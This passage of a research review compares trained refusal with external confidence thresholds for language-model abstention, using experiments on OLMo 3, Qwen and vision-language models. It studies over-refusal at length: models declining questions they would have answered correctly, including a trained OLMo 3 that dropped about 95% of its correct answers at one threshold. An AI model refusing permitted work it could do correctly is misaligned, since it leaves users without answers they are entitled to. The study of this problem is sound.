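These failures could mean that the models don't know their chances of being right or that they can't apply a threshold. To separate the two, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should turn every "give" into "abstain", so the share of answers given should fall by 100 percentage points. The average fall was 3.7 points,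 after subtracting the change at probabilities where both thresholds call for the same decision. Some models' decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so for those models the test doesn't isolate whether they can apply a threshold.

A model can also apply the rule to a number it is given without applying it to its own answers. In the same test, Qwen3-14B's fall was 46 points, but with the extra line, its abstention rate on real questions rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

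The refusals carried some information about correctness. With the "I abstain" line, the 12 checkpoints answered 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 47% when told to answer everything. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) did not clearly improve accuracy. The models were fairly good at finding a few questions they could answer, but they didn't answer more when the lower threshold made that worthwhile.

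### Training OLMo 3 to follow a threshold

These models had no special training to follow a threshold, so Moon trained the final OLMo 3 to do so on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Moon converted the model's P(True) for each question into an estimated probability of being right, using a correction fitted on other labelled questions. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model learned to answer if the estimate was above the threshold and otherwise to write "I don't know". When the prompt stated no threshold or told it never to abstain, it learned to answer.

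The test used questions and thresholds that were absent from training. The trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, so it abstained more when the penalty for errors was lower. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, and its score was indistinguishable from the score for never answering. It declined about 95% of the questions that the original model answered correctly and whose estimated probability was above 0.75.

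One reason may be that training at only two thresholds taught the model little about the thresholds between them. At 0.9, answering was the right choice for only 3.3% of the training questions, so training did little to teach the model anything beyond always declining at that threshold. Moon therefore trained another version at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares both versions with an external threshold on P(True), fitted on labelled TriviaQA questions. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

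| Threshold | Answered, two-threshold training | Answered, four-threshold training | Answered, external threshold | Points per 100, four-threshold training | Points per 100, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.1 | −1.6 |

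After training at four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it hadn't seen. Its decisions were inconsistent on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% after training at two thresholds. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. To pass, its decisions at each new threshold had to match the external threshold's decisions there better than those at neighbouring training thresholds. This is a strict test of whether the model learned the training rule, and a model could fail it but still respond sensibly to the stakes. The extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the four-threshold version also saw 50% more training examples and Moon ran it only once.

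Neither version was robust to rewording. When the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions that the two-threshold version answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to between 93% and 94%. The four-threshold version answered 93%. The request changes neither the question nor the penalty for an error, so the decision whether to answer should have stayed the same.

The same request raised the original OLMo 3's coverage from 38% to 97%, so the weakness existed before training, and training didn't remove it. When the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for an error, the four-threshold version answered 39% of questions at a penalty of 1 and 43% at a penalty of 4. It had learned to respond to the numbers in one sentence, but not to the same stakes stated another way.

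To test whether the refusals reflected self-knowledge, Moon also trained OLMo 3 on labels made from another model's P(True), keeping the number of questions to answer the same. OLMo 3 chose which questions to answer no better when trained on its own labels, although it should have if it was learning about its own abilities. Its choices were better than a simple rule based on question type and the subject's popularity, but no better than a rule based on how often other models got the question right. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult in general.

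Qwen2.5-7B did better. After training at two thresholds, it scored 8.8 points per 100 questions at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −5.4 before training. An external threshold on its P(True), with the correction fitted on questions from the same test sets, scored about 10. Its own labels also led to better choices than another model's, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. Its training data had many more examples of when to answer at a high threshold, since answering was the right choice for 29% of questions at 0.9. But this was a single training run tested on 500 questions, and the comparison didn't include the request for brevity.

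The results for OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5-7B together show that training can produce refusals that depend on a model's own abilities, but doesn't always do so. GracefulRL's model responded strongly to five verbal levels of caution, which is further evidence that a trained model can respond to stakes.

These results reveal little about long reasoning, because the questions in Moon's study usually require a single fact and most replies were limited to 256 tokens. A model might be unable to tell whether it knows an obscure birthday but still notice a contradiction in its working, or the reverse. One reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think, received 100 of the questions and could use up to 4,096 tokens for each. It abstained on 35% at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, and about half of those abstentions were replies that ran out of tokens. The study also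 didn't test frontier models, which abstained more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' case study.

### The same threshold outside the model

A system with an external threshold never answers more questions when the threshold rises, but it may still score poorly. Moon compared the "I abstain" line with an external threshold on P(True), corrected by isotonic regression, for the 12 checkpoints. The correction for each question used labels from other questions in the same test set, which is more favourable than most real deployments. Each cell gives the result for the "I abstain" line first and the external threshold second.

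| Threshold | Answered | Right among answered | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 46% | 82%, 71% | 5, 18 |
| 0.75 | 9%, 17% | 84%, 82% | 3, 5 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 4% | 81%, 89% | −5, 1 |

At 0.5, all 12 checkpoints scored higher with the external threshold. This advantage probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better, since P(True) was not clearly better than the refusals at choosing which questions to answer when both answered the same number. At 0.75 the difference could easily be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods were close to the score for never answering.

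The advantage depended on which questions the labels came from. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored −26 points per 100, worse than never answering. That score implies that only about 52% of the released answers were right. The "I abstain" line needed no labels and scored about 2. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA at 0.5, the correction was too cautious but still scored 28 points, against about 8 for the line.

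This is a failure of calibration rather than ranking, so new labels could fix it. Refusals learned from TriviaQA might also transfer badly. The two-threshold OLMo 3 avoided losing points at 0.75 mainly by declining to answer almost every question.

### Vision-language models under two payoffs

Berman and Deng (2026), in *Good Memory Has ECC*, tested how models that process both text and images respond to stakes. The models saw a long sequence of numbers or a video, then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a short sequence had appeared in it. Under one rule, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong answer lost 1, so answering was worthwhile above 25% confidence. Under the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 4, so the threshold rose to 80%. The prompt included both the points and the required confidence.

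A model that followed the first rule would never abstain, because even a random guess is right about half the time. Under the second rule, it would decline every question on which it was less than 80% sure. In practice, most models answered about as often under both rules, and several answered more often under the harsher one. On text, Qwen3-Omni answered 39% of questions under the first rule and 47% under the second.

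Berman and Deng also measured selectivity, which is how much more often a model is right on the questions it keeps than on those it drops when errors are penalized more heavily. On one set of natural videos, most of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL dropped were ones it had got wrong. Its coverage fell from 67% to 61%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 67% to 74%. Under the heavier penalty, this improved its score from −44 to −19 points per 100 questions, still well below the score for never answering. The model evidently had some information about its errors but used it too little.

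The experiment counts a missing answer as an abstention, so low coverage can reflect unfinished replies rather than decisions to decline. The models also weren't specifically trained to abstain under these rules. The results therefore show that a prompt can have little effect on refusals, but they don't show that training would fail.

### Correct answers lost to refusal

A common objection to trained refusal is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly. Zhang (2026) measured this loss answer by answer in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. After training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about images, Zhang added abstention to that same model in different ways. Some test questions were unanswerable because the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image belonged to another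 question. The model should answer these with "none of the above".

One method trained the model further on examples of abstention. Another left the model unchanged and applied a linear classifier to the model's scores for possible first tokens of its answer. If the classifier's score was below a cut-off, a program replaced the answer with "none of the above". Zhang tried the classifier's default cut-off and two others chosen on separate questions, one to lose no correct answers and the other to lose at most 0.5% of the answerable questions. The table gives results on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable test items.

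| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| External veto, default cut-off | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| External veto, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| External veto, limit of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |

Abstention training lost far more right answers than the veto with a 0.5% limit. The losses fell heavily on recently learned answers. Of the 57 answers that earlier training had corrected, the model kept 23 after abstention training and 55 with the veto. Some of the 140 lost answers may have changed to wrong options rather than refusals, because further training can change any answer.

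But the veto with the default cut-off lost more than twice as many right answers as abstention training did. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on where the cut-off lies, and deciding outside the model doesn't prevent it. An operator can adjust the external veto's cut-off without retraining, though.

On a separate set of 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable items, the model lost 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones after abstention training. It abstained on 71% of the unanswerable items, compared with 66% for the veto with a 0.5% limit. So training a model to refuse doesn't always cause the large loss seen in the first test.

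Correct answers lost to refusals should also be weighed against the errors avoided. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and a right answer earns 1 point while an error loses 3. On average, declining all of them gives up 60 right answers but avoids 40 errors, for a net gain of 120 − 60 = 60 points. A sensible policy will therefore decline many questions that the model would have answered correctly. The objection that refusals lose correct answers is strongest when the model declines questions on which it is usually right, as the two-threshold OLMo 3 did at 0.75.

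Zhang's results don't show whether refusals reflect what the model knows, because the abstention examples were questions that no model could answer. A model can correctly refuse such questions without estimating its own abilities.

### Two users and one refusal

Another objection is that a refusal indicates only that the model's chance of being right is below some cut-off, not how far below. Wrong answers do more harm to some users than to others, so the same cut-off may not suit everyone.

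Berman and Deng's two payoff rules can represent the needs of two users. One is looking for ideas and can discard bad ones, so a right answer earns 3 points and an error loses 1. The other will order expensive parts based on the answer, so a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4. Both ask the same 100 questions. The model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 40, and 20% on each of the remaining 20.

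| Policy | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 156 | −80 |
| Decline below 25% for both | 160 | −20 |
| Decline below 80% for both | 104 | 20 |
| Apply each user's own threshold | 160 | 20 |

The difference comes from the 40 questions in the middle. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 3 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4 points to the first user and 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point to the second. No single refusal policy can give both users the best result, but a stated confidence of 60% can, because each user can compare it with their own threshold.

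Defenders of trained refusal can reply that the model may learn a different refusal policy for each user. Reinforced Hesitation does this with a separate model for each penalty, while GracefulRL uses an instruction about caution. If the instruction works reliably, the refusal still carries only one bit of information, which is the one the user needs. But this can easily fail, as in Moon's results, where the trained OLMo 3 responded to the threshold in one wording but not in another.

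The advantage of a stated confidence also disappears if the number is wrong. If the model reports 85% on the questions where its chance of being correct is 60%, its answers pass the second user's threshold and the score falls from 20 to −20. The one-bit objection is therefore a good argument for confidence scores when labels are available to calibrate them. It is weaker for a user who asks new kinds of questions, because perhaps nobody knows how often the model's 85% answers are correct on those questions.

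### Later training and users who want an answer

Later training can undo correct refusals by changing how often a model answers. In Zhang's experiment, training on answerable questions lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 54.6%. Shi and colleagues found a much larger fall after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A model that has learned to answer more questions should abstain less on those questions, but both experiments measured abstention on unanswerable questions, where better knowledge gives no reason to abstain less.

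Later training can also make an external threshold unreliable. Moon found that preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average, with almost no change in accuracy. But temperature scaling removed nearly all of the added calibration error, and the ranking of answers barely changed. This repair therefore takes much less work than retraining a model to refuse, although it still needs labels. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a correction fitted on 100 labelled questions scored worse than never answering, but one fitted on 200 scored better.

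Developers could instead use a ternary reward during the training that improves the model's answers, so that the refusal point can move as the model improves. That change doesn't help someone who fine-tunes a released model with an ordinary reward for right answers.

Users may also prefer an imperfect answer to none, which is reasonable when the answer is easy to check. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a user, the effort of checking it is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, and the check catches every error. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − 0.1 points, so the user should want it whenever p is above 10%. A short program can check the answer to the counting problem, but checking an obscure birthday may take as long as finding it without the model.

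But users may prefer answers because they don't know which ones are wrong. A user who sees 456 with a confident explanation may find it more helpful than "I don't know" until the error causes a problem. Users' satisfaction when they first read a reply is therefore a poor measure of whether the model should have answered. Moon, Berman and Deng and Zhang all score replies by fixed rules, so their results don't show how often users would choose a doubtful answer if they knew its chance of being right.

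A system can satisfy some of these users by showing a doubtful answer with a warning. This is easy with an external threshold because the answer already exists, but with trained refusal the user has to ask again. Asking again worked in Moon's experiment. The two-threshold OLMo 3 was as accurate as the original when told never to abstain, so training had changed when the model answered without removing its knowledge.

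### When a score on the final answer comes too late

The best argument for trained refusal may be that an agent can do damage, such as deleting the wrong records, before it writes a final answer. A low confidence score at the end comes too late to prevent this. It would be better for the agent to detect the risk before acting and choose a safe fallback, such as stopping or asking a person. GracefulRL's results in Minesweeper show that a model can learn this, because the trained model hit fewer mines without winning fewer games.

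The argument is sound for irreversible actions. Many agents, however, produce something that can wait for approval. A coding agent can write its changes in a separate copy of the software, so the finished work can be scored before the changes affect anyone. The same is true of a draft email or a proposed payment.

An external program can also intervene before the end by requiring a minimum confidence before each risky action, just as the stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues checks a reasoning chain before each token. If a final score comes too late, that is a reason to check earlier, which either the model or an external program could do.

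A check on each action needs a strict threshold because risk accumulates over a task. If an agent takes 20 risky actions and each has a 97% chance of being safe, all 20 will be safe only 54% of the time if the risks are independent. A check that requires 95% confidence would still approve each one. The check has to account for the risk of the whole task, and *Last Step Matters* found that agents can be badly overconfident halfway through a task.

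An agent trained to fall back relies on the same information as an external confidence score. If the agent misreads a file without noticing, it is no more likely to stop than the score is to drop. Training can teach an agent which signs of trouble to look for, but one could also fit an external predictor to those signs.

Learning has a clearer advantage when there is a safer way to continue. Suppose an agent needs to overwrite a database. Success scores 1 point, stopping scores 0, and destroying the records scores −9. Overwriting immediately has a 90% chance of success, so its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A gate can only allow or stop the overwrite, and both have an expected score of 0. Making a backup first deducts 0.05 points but lets the agent restore the records after a failure, which raises the expected score to 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. An agent that has learned to avoid irreversible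 errors may choose the backup before any gate intervenes.

Even here, the external gate could reject the action and let the agent propose another, or the operator could require a backup before every overwrite. These rules work only for dangers someone anticipated, while a trained agent might recognise new ones. But a request for brevity was enough to undo OLMo 3's trained refusals, whereas a rule that blocks overwriting without a backup doesn't depend on how the user words the task.

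Arora and colleagues compared different ways of training a Minesweeper player. They didn't test the player trained without a fallback reward alongside an external gate that estimates the chance of hitting a mine before each move and ends the game when the risk is too high. Their experiment therefore doesn't settle whether agents need to learn to fall back.
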